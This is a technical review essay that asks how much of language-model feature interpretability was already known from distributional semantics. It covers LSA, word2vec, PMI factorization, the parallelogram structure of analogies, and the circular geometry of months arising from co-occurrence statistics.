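# How much of feature interpretability in language models was already known from distributional semantics

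## The two bodies of research and what would count as rediscovery

Distributional semantics is the study of word meaning through the contexts in which words occur. Linguists worked out the idea by hand in the 1950s, and from about 1990 psychologists and computer scientists automated it with programs that take in a large collection of text and return a vector, or list of numbers, for each word. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Feature interpretability is newer and studies large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. It aims to split the vectors inside these networks into parts that a person can name, such as positive sentiment or the topic of dogs.

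Findings from the two fields often sound alike. For instance, researchers in both have found that a property such as gender corresponds to a direction in vector space. Whether the later findings are rediscoveries depends on what the earlier field had shown and on how strictly one defines "the same finding".

### Word meaning from word counts

The American linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that differences in meaning go along with differences in distribution, the surroundings in which words occur. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, retell one of his examples, in which *oculist* and *eye-doctor* occur in nearly the same surroundings, while *oculist* and *lawyer* share only some of theirs. Sahlgren pointed out in *The distributional hypothesis* (2008) that Harris's claim allows a linguist to rank pairs of words by closeness but does not specify what kind of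 closeness, so a simple model may place antonyms as near to each other as synonyms.

The British linguist J. R. Firth supplied the slogan in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." By "company" Firth meant the social situation of the speakers as well as the neighboring words, but the later programs used only the words. According to Brunila and LaViolette, most of the papers behind those programs cited neither Harris nor Firth, so researchers were already citing few of their predecessors before language models.

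The idea of a *space* of meanings came from psychology. Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, traces it to Charles Osgood and colleagues, who in the 1950s asked people to rate words on scales between opposites such as good and bad, a method called the semantic differential. A word's ratings serve as its coordinates. Counting words in text avoids two drawbacks that Lund and Burgess (1996), in *Producing high-dimensional semantic spaces from lexical co-occurrence*, saw in this method: the experimenter has to choose the scales and hope that they suffice, and has to collect a judgment for every word on every scale.

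The counts go into a co-occurrence matrix, a table with one row per word. In one version, the columns are documents, and each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the document. In the other, the columns are also words, and each cell holds the number of times the two words occur near each other.

Latent semantic analysis (LSA) uses the table of documents. In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) used the opening of each of the 30,473 articles in a student encyclopedia, up to 2,000 characters per article and 4.6 million words in total. Their table had 60,768 rows, one for each word form that occurred in at least two openings. After counting, LSA has three more steps.

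The first is to weight the counts. If word $i$ occurs $f_{ij}$ times in sample $j$, the cell becomes

$$x_{ij} = \frac{\ln(1+f_{ij})}{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{ij}\log p_{ij},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of the word's occurrences that fall in sample $j$. The entropy $H_i$ is large for a word that is spread evenly over the encyclopedia, like *the*, and dividing by it makes such words count for little.

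Landauer and Dumais then reduced the table using singular value decomposition, which rewrites it as a product of three matrices, $X = WSP^{\top}$. The middle matrix is diagonal, and its entries measure how much of the variation in the table each new dimension accounts for. Landauer and Dumais kept only the 300 largest entries. This gave every word 300 coordinates, each of which mixes information from every cell of the original table.

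The last step is to compare words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

LSA captures more than which words occur together, mostly because it reduces the table to fewer dimensions. Landauer, Foltz and Laham's *An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis* (1998) shows this with a toy example. Its table covers twelve words and the titles of nine technical memos, five about how people use computers and four about the mathematics of graphs. *Human* and *user* never occur in the same title, and their rows correlate at −0.38. After reduction to two dimensions the correlation is 0.94, because both words share titles with *computer*, *system* and *interface*. *Human* and *minors*, a term from graph theory, never share a title either, but their correlation drops from −0.29 to −0.83.

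Landauer and Dumais tested the full-size version on 80 retired synonym questions from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. Each question gives a word and four alternatives, and LSA's answer was the alternative with the largest cosine to the given word. For six questions with words missing from the encyclopedia, they credited LSA with a quarter of a point each. LSA scored 51.5 out of 80, or 64.4 percent. A large sample of applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 51.6, or 64.5 percent. The table compares these results, adjusted for guessing, with cruder ways of using the same text. The last row comes from Landauer and colleagues.

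| Who or what chose the synonym | Correct, adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|
| College applicants | 52.7% |
| LSA with 300 dimensions | 52.5% |
| LSA with no reduction | 16% |
| LSA with two or three dimensions | 13% |
| Whichever alternative shares most paragraphs with the question word | 11% |

Landauer and Dumais tried many numbers of dimensions on the same test, which inflates the top score a little. But scores stayed between 45 and 53 percent over a fairly broad region around 300 dimensions, so luck probably doesn't explain the threefold gain over the unreduced table. The tie with the applicants calls for more caution, because most of them were second-language learners and LSA ignores word order, which suggests that a synonym test is not very demanding. LSA also made odd errors, such as putting *physician* slightly closer to *nurse* (cosine 0.47) than to *doctor* (0.41).

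In the 1990s, LSA produced distances between words that agreed fairly well with human judgment, but it did not provide interpretations of its dimensions. Landauer and colleagues likened these dimensions to the semantic features that psychologists had long postulated as the basis of word meaning, though they added that hardly anyone had yet tried to match the two.

The Hyperspace Analogue to Language (HAL) starts from a word-by-word table of co-occurrence counts. Lund and Burgess slid a ten-word window over 160 million words from Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups. Whenever two words fell within the window, the program added to their cell in the table, adding more the closer together they were. It counted preceding and following neighbors separately, then joined the two sets of counts into one vector for each of roughly 70,000 words. The nearest neighbors of *cardboard* included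 *plastic*, *rubber* and *glass*. *Road* and *street* had very similar vectors even though they seldom appear together. When Lund and Burgess projected the vectors for some animals, body parts and places onto two dimensions, the three groups separated, except that *tooth* appeared among the animals.

Word2vec, which followed in 2013, learns by predicting words instead of counting co-occurrences. Arseniev-Koehler (2021) describes the training in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*. The program hides a word, averages the vectors of the words around the gap and predicts the word whose vector is closest to that average. When the prediction is wrong, it shifts the vectors slightly so that the same context would give a better prediction next time, and it repeats this through the whole text. The model has only one table of vectors and an average, with no stack of layers. In *GloVe*,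 Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) returned to compressing a co-occurrence matrix and also tried to explain why arithmetic on word vectors gives sensible results. Predicting and counting are more similar than they look, because word2vec implicitly factorizes a matrix of word statistics.

LSA, HAL, word2vec and GloVe all produce static word vectors, so each word has the same vector in every sentence. Boleda illustrates the limitation with *mouse*, which has a single vector whether the sentence is about an animal running or a computer device breaking.

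### Features inside language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, that depends on the context, so *mouse* has a different activation in a computer manual than in a fable. The stack begins, however, with a table of one fixed vector per token. Boleda compares this table to the older distributional models and calls it, in effect, the model's lexicon.

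A concept direction is a direction in the space of activations along which a property such as sentiment varies. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent many concepts as directions whose contributions add up. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as

$$f(\ell) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(\ell)\, a_i .$$

Here $f(\ell)$ is the activation for a text $\ell$, $z_i(\ell)$ is the strength of feature $i$ in that text, and $a_i$ is the feature's direction.

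A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a property from activations. In the same notation, it is a vector $b_i$ for which $\langle b_i, f(\ell)\rangle$ is close to $z_i(\ell)$. Garg and colleagues show that $b_i$ can differ from $a_i$, though people sometimes treat them as the same, because a probe for one feature mainly has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the *other* features. A successful probe therefore proves that a linear readout exists, but it doesn't identify the direction along which the model stores the feature.

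In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. This works as long as few features are active at once. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most $k$ out of $m$ features are active in any text, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to read every feature linearly within a fixed error. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

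If features overlap like this, single coordinates will be hard to interpret, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual remedy. An SAE is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), an encoder turns the activation $h$ into a much longer code $z = f(W_e h + b_e)$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{h} = g(W_d z + b_d)$. Training pushes $\hat{h}$ toward $h$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at or near zero. To name an entry, researchers commonly gather the tokens on which it is largest, with their surrounding text, and prompt a language model for a short description, as outlined in *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025).

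Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output. For example, adding a positive multiple of a sentiment direction should make the text more cheerful, and adding a negative multiple should make it less cheerful.

Directions may not capture all the structure in a language model's representations. Researchers have found circular representations of weekdays and months that models use in date arithmetic. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reviews such cases and concludes that there is still no accepted theory of how language models organize meaning. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) argues that small local subspaces are a better unit because isolated directions miss complex structure. However, most of the work that is naturally compared with word vectors is about linear representations.

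That comparison is possible because the equation for $f(\ell)$ has no term specific to deep networks. If we replace the text with a single word and the activation with that word's LSA or GloVe vector, the equation becomes a hypothesis about static word vectors, which the same probes can test. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a property of the text that exists whether or not any model represents it, and they trace the observation of linear structure to early work on word vectors.

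### Where the earlier period ends

A claim that one field found something first depends on dates. Count models such as LSA and HAL clearly predate the deep-learning era. So does the practice of asking people to rate concepts, as in the semantic differential, or to list their properties, such as "has wings" for a bird. Psychologists call data sets of these properties feature norms.

Word2vec and GloVe are awkward cases because they involve no deep network but date from 2013 and 2014, when deep learning was already well under way. The studies that split word vectors into sparse, nameable parts are more recent still. These studies can show that nameable parts do not require a deep network or a vector that changes with the sentence, but they cannot show that anyone knew this in 1997. A result from LSA can support both conclusions.

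### Three verdicts

A finding about language models was *already known from word-vector models* if researchers had reported the same regularity in word vectors, on a comparable test, before anyone reported it in activations. A clear example is subtracting *man* from *woman* to get a gender direction, which researchers did with word2vec vectors years before they applied the same method to activations. Under the rule about dates, this example is not evidence of what researchers knew in the LSA period.

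A finding is *an extension of an earlier result* if the earlier result has the same form and the newer work adds something substantial, such as much higher accuracy, sensitivity to context or a demonstrated effect on behavior. In 2009 Louwerse and Zwaan used LSA to recover the relative locations of cities from text. A probe that places tens of thousands of towns on the globe more accurately extends that result.

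A finding is *without earlier counterpart* if no word-vector study reported anything of the same form, often because static vectors could not have shown it. One example is induction heads, components of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict that whatever followed it will follow again. A table of fixed vectors cannot carry out this procedure.

These verdicts apply to individual findings rather than whole papers, since one paper can contain findings of each sort. They also depend on what counts as a comparable test, and under a loose standard nearly everything would count as old. LSA's score on the TOEFL, for example, shows that distances between word vectors track similarity of meaning. This is a different regularity from activations splitting into nameable features, so the score does not anticipate that claim, and Landauer and colleagues acknowledged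 that the work of naming features had barely begun.

### Credit, and evidence about the model

People tend to conflate two complaints about feature interpretability. One is that its researchers take credit for other people's discoveries. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that current work is often "rediscovering their findings", meaning mainly those of the language researchers who had been analyzing neural networks since about 2016. In a footnote, they trace the vector methods further back, to distributional semantics and LSA.

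The other complaint concerns evidence. If a probe can decode a city's location from a model's activations, the model may contain something like a map, or the probe may only be picking up the fact that cities in the same region appear in similar contexts in text. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran four published analyses, on place, time, pain and emotion, using static word vectors instead of activations. Much of the decoding still worked. Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding alone cannot distinguish a representation of the property from information already present in fixed word associations.

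Either complaint can be right when the other is wrong. Barenholtz found that static vectors separate sentences about pain from closely matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, meaning that a randomly chosen pain sentence outscores a randomly chosen control about 85 to 88 percent of the time. Barenholtz also reports that nobody had previously applied this kind of control to claims about a model's internal states. The researchers who first decoded pain from language models may therefore deserve full credit for it, but the decoding alone reveals little about the models that we couldn't also learn from a table of word vectors. The reverse can be true of steering. The method for finding the direction may come straight from the word-vector literature, but if adding the direction changes what the model writes, that is a fact about the model that no analysis of word vectors alone could have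 established.

Barenholtz treats the static baseline as a floor on what word associations can achieve, because fixed vectors capture them rather badly. For example, *sharp* has the same vector in *a sharp pain* and *a sharp suit*. If static vectors match a language model, the decoding result gives no reason to credit the model with more than word associations. If the model does better, it may have built a map, or it may just have learned better word associations from far more text.

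## Mathematical results: how word counts produce linear structure

Word2vec adjusts its vectors until they predict which words occur near each other. The finished vectors have a gender direction, even though word2vec receives no information about gender or royalty. Since 2014, researchers have largely explained why. They can now calculate word vectors from a table of counts without training, and they have proved that certain patterns in the counts produce parallel offsets or circles. There is no such proof for language models, only evidence that their activations often have similar shapes.

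### From word counts to word vectors

Most of these results use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}.$$

Suppose two words each make up one in a thousand words of a text. If someone shuffled the text, the two would form about one in a million of its pairs of nearby words. If they form eight in a million in the original text, their PMI is $\log 8$, or about 2.1. A PMI of zero means they co-occur as often as they would by chance, and a negative PMI means they co-occur less often.

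Church and Hanks introduced PMI to language processing in 1990. Levy and Goldberg's 2014 paper, *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that word2vec arrives at PMI without being designed to use it. A reviewer of the paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, remarked that year that researchers had long known from experience that PMI was a good way to weight a co-occurrence matrix.

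Their proof concerns the skip-gram version of word2vec with negative sampling, which trains on one pair of words at a time. Each word has two vectors, $w$ for when it is the word in focus and $c$ for when it is a neighbor. For every real pair in the text, the program draws $k$ random words as false neighbors. It then changes the vectors so that the dot product $x = w \cdot c$ becomes large for real pairs and small for false ones. If a pair occurs $N$ times and chance would give $E$ occurrences, the part of the training objective that involves this pair is

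$$\ell(x) = N \log \sigma(x) + kE \log \sigma(-x), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The first term grows with $x$ and the second shrinks. The best compromise is where the derivative is zero, which gives $N\sigma(-x) = kE\sigma(x)$. Because $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x) = e^x$, it follows that

$$x = \log\frac{N}{E} - \log k = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \log k .$$

So the ideal dot product of a word vector and a neighbor vector is the two words' PMI minus a constant. If we stack the word vectors into one matrix and the neighbor vectors into another, their product is the table of shifted PMI values. In this sense, word2vec implicitly factorizes the table.

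The derivation assumes that every dot product can take its own best value, which requires a very large number of dimensions. Levy and Goldberg used a vocabulary of 189,533 words and vectors of 100 to 1,000 dimensions. With one false neighbor per real pair, the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 31.4 percent at 100 dimensions and by 7.4 percent at 1,000. Their result identifies the table that word2vec approximates but doesn't show which approximation it reaches.

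The singular value decomposition used in LSA works badly on raw PMI. Two words that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, and pairs that rarely do have large negative values. The decomposition uses most of its capacity to fit these extreme values.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found the answer for a close approximation of word2vec. They gave each word a single vector, replaced the training objective with its Taylor expansion around zero, and chose weights for the word pairs that make the algebra tractable. Training then amounts to making the dot products of the word vectors match a table $M^\star$ as closely as possible, where

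$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} .$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. The entries are close to PMI for pairs that co-occur about as often as they would by chance, but they stay between −2 and 2. The pair from the example above gets 1.56 instead of 2.08, and a pair that never occurs together gets −2 instead of minus infinity.

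The solution uses the eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers $v$ that the matrix only rescales, so that $M^\star v = \lambda v$, and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. In this case an eigenvector contains one number for each word in the vocabulary. Karkada and colleagues proved that, with $d$ dimensions, the vector for word $i$ is

$$w_i = \left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,v_1(i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,v_2(i),\ \dots,\ \sqrt{\lambda_d}\,v_d(i)\right),$$

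where $v_1$ to $v_d$ are the eigenvectors with the $d$ largest eigenvalues. Anyone with the counts can therefore compute the vectors directly. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words from Wikipedia, vectors from this recipe solved 66.3 percent of a standard set of analogies, against 68.0 percent for word2vec and 8.4 percent for a plain decomposition of PMI. The simplifications evidently lose very little.

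During training, the eigenvectors appear one after another, starting with the one that has the largest eigenvalue. When the training text is Wikipedia, the first three correspond to broad topics. The words closest to the first are names such as *jones*, *scott* and *gary*, which suggests biography, and the next two are about government and geography. Later ones are harder to interpret. For example, the words closest to the hundredth component of the word2vec vectors include *il*, *northern*, *worker* and *oak*.

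A concept direction is usually not one of these eigenvectors. For example, the offset between verb forms such as *went* and *going* mostly combines a few of the top ones, many of which relate to history or to change over time. The formula for $w_i$ also holds only up to a rotation, because rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product the same. Single coordinates of a word vector therefore have no meaning of their own, even when the space contains meaningful directions. Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty with activations.

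### Why analogies become parallelograms

A small example shows how counts can produce a gender direction. Suppose the PMI of two words is the sum of a gender part and a royalty part. The gender part is +1 if the words have the same gender and −1 if they differ. The royalty part is +2 if both words are royal or neither is, and −2 otherwise. The following table gives the resulting PMIs for four words.

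| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **king** | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| **queen** | 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| **man** | −1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| **woman** | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Subtracting the row for *queen* from the row for *king* gives (2, −2, 2, −2), and subtracting *woman* from *man* gives the same list. The royalty parts cancel because the two words in each pair are equally associated with royalty, so only the gender difference remains.

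The compressed vectors keep this property. The table has two eigenvectors with eigenvalues above zero. One of them, $(1,-1,1,-1)/2$, separates male from female and has eigenvalue 4. The other, $(1,1,-1,-1)/2$, separates royal from common and has eigenvalue 8. Multiplying by the square roots of the eigenvalues gives each word two coordinates:

$$\text{king} = (1, \sqrt2), \quad \text{queen} = (-1, \sqrt2), \quad \text{man} = (1, -\sqrt2), \quad \text{woman} = (-1, -\sqrt2).$$

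The words are the corners of a rectangle, and *king* − *man* + *woman* is exactly *queen*.

Because PMI is a logarithm, adding terms in PMI corresponds to multiplying factors in the counts. The example therefore assumes that royalty multiplies how often a word occurs near *throne* by the same factor for men and women. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues proved the general case in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025). In their model, a word is a list of $d$ yes-or-no attributes, every possible list is a word, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. The PMI table then has rank at most $d+1$, so $d+1$ dimensions are enough to reproduce it. Every analogy holds exactly, however strong or weak the attributes are.

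The logarithm is important because the table of raw ratios $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$ has additional eigenvectors for combinations of attributes, such as being both royal and female. Analogies can still work when the vectors have few dimensions, but they get worse as added dimensions bring in more of these combinations. Korchinski and colleagues found the same on Wikipedia, where vectors from the logarithmic table solved more analogies than vectors from the raw one.

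Real vocabularies don't contain a word for every combination of attributes, and real counts are noisy, but the result is surprisingly robust to both problems. In a simulation with twelve attributes, Korchinski and colleagues added noise and kept only 15 percent of the words, which removed more than 97 percent of the table. Analogies still worked very well.

They could also explain the odd finding from 2020 that the gender analogy survives even after the removal of every sentence that contains both words of a pair such as *king* and *queen*. Gender affects how *king* co-occurs with much of the vocabulary, and the deleted pairs are a tiny share of that evidence. With twelve attributes, the eigenvalues are on the order of $2^{12} = 4{,}096$, while the deletion can shift them by only about $\sqrt{2^{12}} = 64$. When Korchinski and colleagues set the corresponding entries of the Wikipedia table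 to chance level, accuracy barely fell.

None of this theory started with language models. In 2014, Pennington and colleagues reasoned from ratios such as $P(\chi \mid \text{king})/P(\chi \mid \text{queen})$, the factor by which a word $\chi$ is more likely near *king* than near *queen*. Requiring this ratio to equal the one for *man* and *woman* is the same as requiring equal differences in PMI. In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), Ethayarajh and colleagues proved an exact condition for analogies. If the vectors reproduce the table perfectly, an analogy holds across a set of word pairs only when a shifted form of PMI is the same for every pair and some further requirements are met. Work on word vectors had therefore already shown that offsets are parallel and explained a good part of why.

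The idea that a word is a list of attributes is older still. Korchinski and colleagues took it from psychology, citing Rumelhart and Abrahamson's 1973 paper on analogy and a 2005 set of feature norms.

Their model does not handle words with several meanings, such as *bank*, or attributes that form a hierarchy. Nava and Wyart (2026) addressed hierarchies in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They assumed that co-occurrence depends on how far apart two words are in a taxonomy, so that *dog* and *cat* would co-occur more than *dog* and *hammer*. When distance is measured in WordNet, a hand-built taxonomy of English words, the average entry of $M^\star$ is indeed positive for close words and drops quickly to about zero as distance increases. The top eigenvectors then capture the coarse structure of the taxonomy, and each further dimension adds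 finer detail.

### Why months form a circle

Engels and colleagues reported that language models place the months of the year on a circle in their activations. Yes-or-no attributes can't account for that shape, but it follows from word counts, as an example with four seasons shows.

Suppose that each season has similarity 1 to itself, 0 to its two neighbors and −1 to the opposite season. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the table is

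$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0 & -1\\ -1 & 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & -1 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its four eigenvectors are easy to check by multiplication.

| Eigenvector | Pattern over the year | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | constant | 0 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | cosine, one cycle per year | 2 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | alternating, two cycles per year | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | sine, one cycle per year | 2 |

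Only the cosine and the sine contribute to the vectors. Scaling each to length 1 and multiplying it by $\sqrt2$, the square root of the eigenvalue, puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The four seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the table's only rule is that similarity depends on how far apart two seasons are.

Any table that follows such a rule for points on a ring has waves as its eigenvectors. The similarities only determine how large each wave is. If we change the similarity of opposite seasons from −1 to −0.5, the eigenvalues of the sine and cosine fall to 1.5, and those of the constant and alternating patterns rise to 0.5. The constant pattern moves all the seasons by the same amount, so it doesn't change their arrangement. The alternating pattern lifts winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle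 into the shape of a potato chip.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) turned this into a general theory in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Words have what they call translation symmetry if the co-occurrence of any two, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them on a calendar, timeline or map. For instance, January and February should have about the same PMI as November and December. In Wikipedia, the months and years follow this rule fairly well, and their association falls off roughly exponentially with distance.

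If $t$ is the time of year as a fraction between 0 and 1, the vector for a month is then proportional to

$$\left(a_1\cos 2\pi t,\ a_1 \sin 2\pi t,\ a_2 \cos 4\pi t,\ a_2 \sin 4\pi t,\ \dots\right), \qquad a_n \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how far the association between months reaches. This kind of description, in which each coordinate is a wave, is called Fourier geometry. The sizes $a_n$ get smaller as the waves get faster, so a plot of the two largest components shows a circle. The faster waves add the ripples that people see when they plot three or more.

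The timeline of historical years has two ends, so its waves don't have to complete whole cycles, and the years form an open curve. In the Wikipedia vectors, this curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years that the rule of equal treatment doesn't hold there. The 48 contiguous US states are spread unevenly over a map, so there is no simple formula for the eigenvectors, and Karkada and colleagues computed them numerically. The top eigenvectors change slowly across the country, as expected from the theory.

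The same mathematics explains why a linear probe can recover a date or a position. A probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, and a weighted sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line. As the number of components $r$ grows, the squared error falls at least as fast as about $r^{-1/D}$, where $D$ is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map. Any vectors with this symmetry should therefore have linearly decodable latitude and longitude, as Gurnee and Tegmark found for activations.

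Karkada and colleagues tested whether the months form a circle merely because texts list them in order. They edited the co-occurrence table, setting the value for every pair of months to exactly what chance would give. Their abstract describes the test as deleting all sentences in which two months co-occur, but editing the table is slightly milder because it keeps the information in those sentences about months and other words. With 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors came close to the original co-occurrence values.

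The information about the order of the months comes from other words. *Ski* occurs more often with *December* than with *August*, while *beach* occurs more often with *August*. Ten strongly seasonal words, together with the twelve months, were enough to recover the order, but the number words from *one* to *seventeen* did not help. In the mathematical model, time of year is a hidden variable that influences many words. The eigenvalues for the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the erased block stays at 12 × 12 entries, so its effect becomes negligible.

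The months still form a circle only if the vectors have many fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words. With one dimension per word, the dot products would reproduce the erased entries. With fewer dimensions, the months must share some with words like *ski* and *beach*, and their associations with those words restore the order. LSA relied on the same effect in the 1990s, when *human* and *user* ended up with similar vectors even though they never appeared in the same title.

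Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured how well the rule fits and extended it to other symmetries. In a small Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens, the distance between two months explained 87 percent of the variance in their co-occurrence. They also studied the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Transposing or inverting all the chords together leaves their co-occurrences roughly unchanged, so the theory predicts that the chord vectors form two interlocking circles, one for major chords and one for minor. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine of 0.98. Since chord sequences are not language, this result supports the claim that such shapes come from symmetry in the data and do not depend on knowing what the symbols mean.

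Researchers first saw the month circle in language models, and Karkada and colleagues later presented its appearance in simple word vectors as a new and surprising observation. The researchers who found it in activations were therefore not rediscovering a known result about word vectors. But a table of word counts is enough to produce the circle, so it is weak evidence that a model has any special understanding of the calendar.

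### An account based on next-token training

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) traces linear structure to training, whereas all of the results above trace it to the text. In the paper's model, a text determines the values of some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others undetermined. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender. The next token depends on the values of all the concepts, so it is *king* if the ruler is male and *queen* if the ruler is female.

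A language model computes a vector $f(x)$ for the text so far and has an output vector $g(y)$ for each possible next token. The probability of a token is proportional to $e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}$, and so

$$\log\frac{P(\text{king}\mid x)}{P(\text{queen}\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})\big).$$

For the first argument, suppose that the odds of male against female are the same in all texts that leave gender open, for every pair of words. Then the offset from *queen* to *king* and the offset from *woman* to *man* have the same dot product with $f(x)$ for every such text, so the two offsets can't differ in any direction that those texts cover. This is essentially the same cancellation as in the PMI table. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this half of their theory is in line with earlier work on word vectors, so it counts as an extension of an earlier result.

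Their second argument was new. When a text does establish that the gender is male, *queen* should have probability zero. The formula can't produce an exact zero, so training keeps increasing the dot product between $f(x)$ and the offset indefinitely. Mathematicians already knew that in this situation gradient descent, the standard training method, keeps making the offset longer, while the offset's direction converges to the one that separates the two classes of text by the widest margin. The same texts establish gender for *king* and *queen* as for *man* and *woman*, so both offsets end up pointing the same way. They also proved that the difference between the vectors of male and female texts lines up with these offsets.

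Jiang and colleagues then simulated worlds with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies between them. After training, the offsets for a given concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more. In LLaMA-2, an open language model from Meta, offsets for the same concept also pointed in similar directions, and offsets for different concepts were nearly perpendicular, but the pattern was weaker than in the simulations.

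The simulations are the best argument for this account, because the parallel offsets appeared whatever probabilities the random draw produced. If the offsets appear under any statistics, it seems wrong to attribute them to the statistics of English. But the simulated data consisted entirely of yes-or-no concepts, with a separate token for every combination. This is very close to what Korchinski and colleagues assumed about words, and it leaves open why real text should resemble such data. This account also does not explain why months form a circle and years an open curve, which the theory of translation symmetry derives from the counts.

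The two accounts may both be partly right. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) combines elements of each and describes how concepts emerge during next-token training as principal components of the training data's statistics. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) examines when semantic geometry can arise without co-occurrence to produce it. If this happens often, word counts would be sufficient but not necessary for linear structure.

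The question of rediscovery depends less on this dispute than it may seem to, because on either account a very simple model acquires parallel offsets. The proofs by Jiang and colleagues treat $f$ and $g$ as lookup tables, with one freely adjustable vector for each text and each token. Their model has no layers and no attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between tokens. Finding parallel offsets in a language model therefore reveals little about what its layers do.

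### From word vectors to language models

The theorems about eigenvectors, parallelograms and circles apply to word-embedding models. Nobody has proved that a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, must have the same geometry, so the evidence for extending the theory to transformers comes from measurements.

Karkada and colleagues (2026) compared their predictions with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the activation at the last token. The months formed a circle, the years formed an open curve, and the main patterns across the US states resembled those on the map. The predictions and activations agreed more in shape than in exact values. Even for word vectors, the theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes, partly because its simplest version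 assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, while about half of the real table's eigenvalues are negative.

Some of the structure in Gemma comes from how text is split into tokens, not from co-occurrence between months or places. Numbers are split into single digits, so years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar activations. For the states, the largest component separated two-token names, such as *New York*, from the rest, and Karkada and colleagues left that component out of the comparison.

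The word vector for *May* is in the wrong place because it also represents the verb, and Karkada and colleagues excluded it when they computed the components. Gemma can use the rest of the sentence to identify *May* as a month, and the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer. This goes beyond what word vectors can do, and the theory does not cover it.

Another approach is to test whether counts in the training data predict which linear structure a model has. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) did so for factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For some relations, a single linear map takes the model's representation of the subject to that of the object. The study counted how often subjects and objects occur together in the training text of two OLMo models and GPT-J. The higher the average count for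 a relation, the more likely such a map was to exist. Above a certain threshold, a map was very likely to exist even early in training. This is a correlation, since the study did not retrain the models on altered text, but it links linear structure in transformers to the kind of count used in a co-occurrence matrix.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found a related pattern when they compared language models with text-embedding models. The models agreed more about common words than rare ones, and their disagreement was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency. Sampling error falls with sample size in the same way, so we would expect this pattern if the models were estimating the same underlying statistics from limited text.

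Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that language models arrange stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalyzed the activations and found, in five of seven models, the additional spherical waves that their theory predicts. They then computed word vectors from four old astronomy books with only 131,000 tokens in total. The positions these vectors gave for the objects had an average cosine of 0.55 to the true positions, which is far from precise but well above chance. Storan and colleagues conclude only that the same rule might describe language models.

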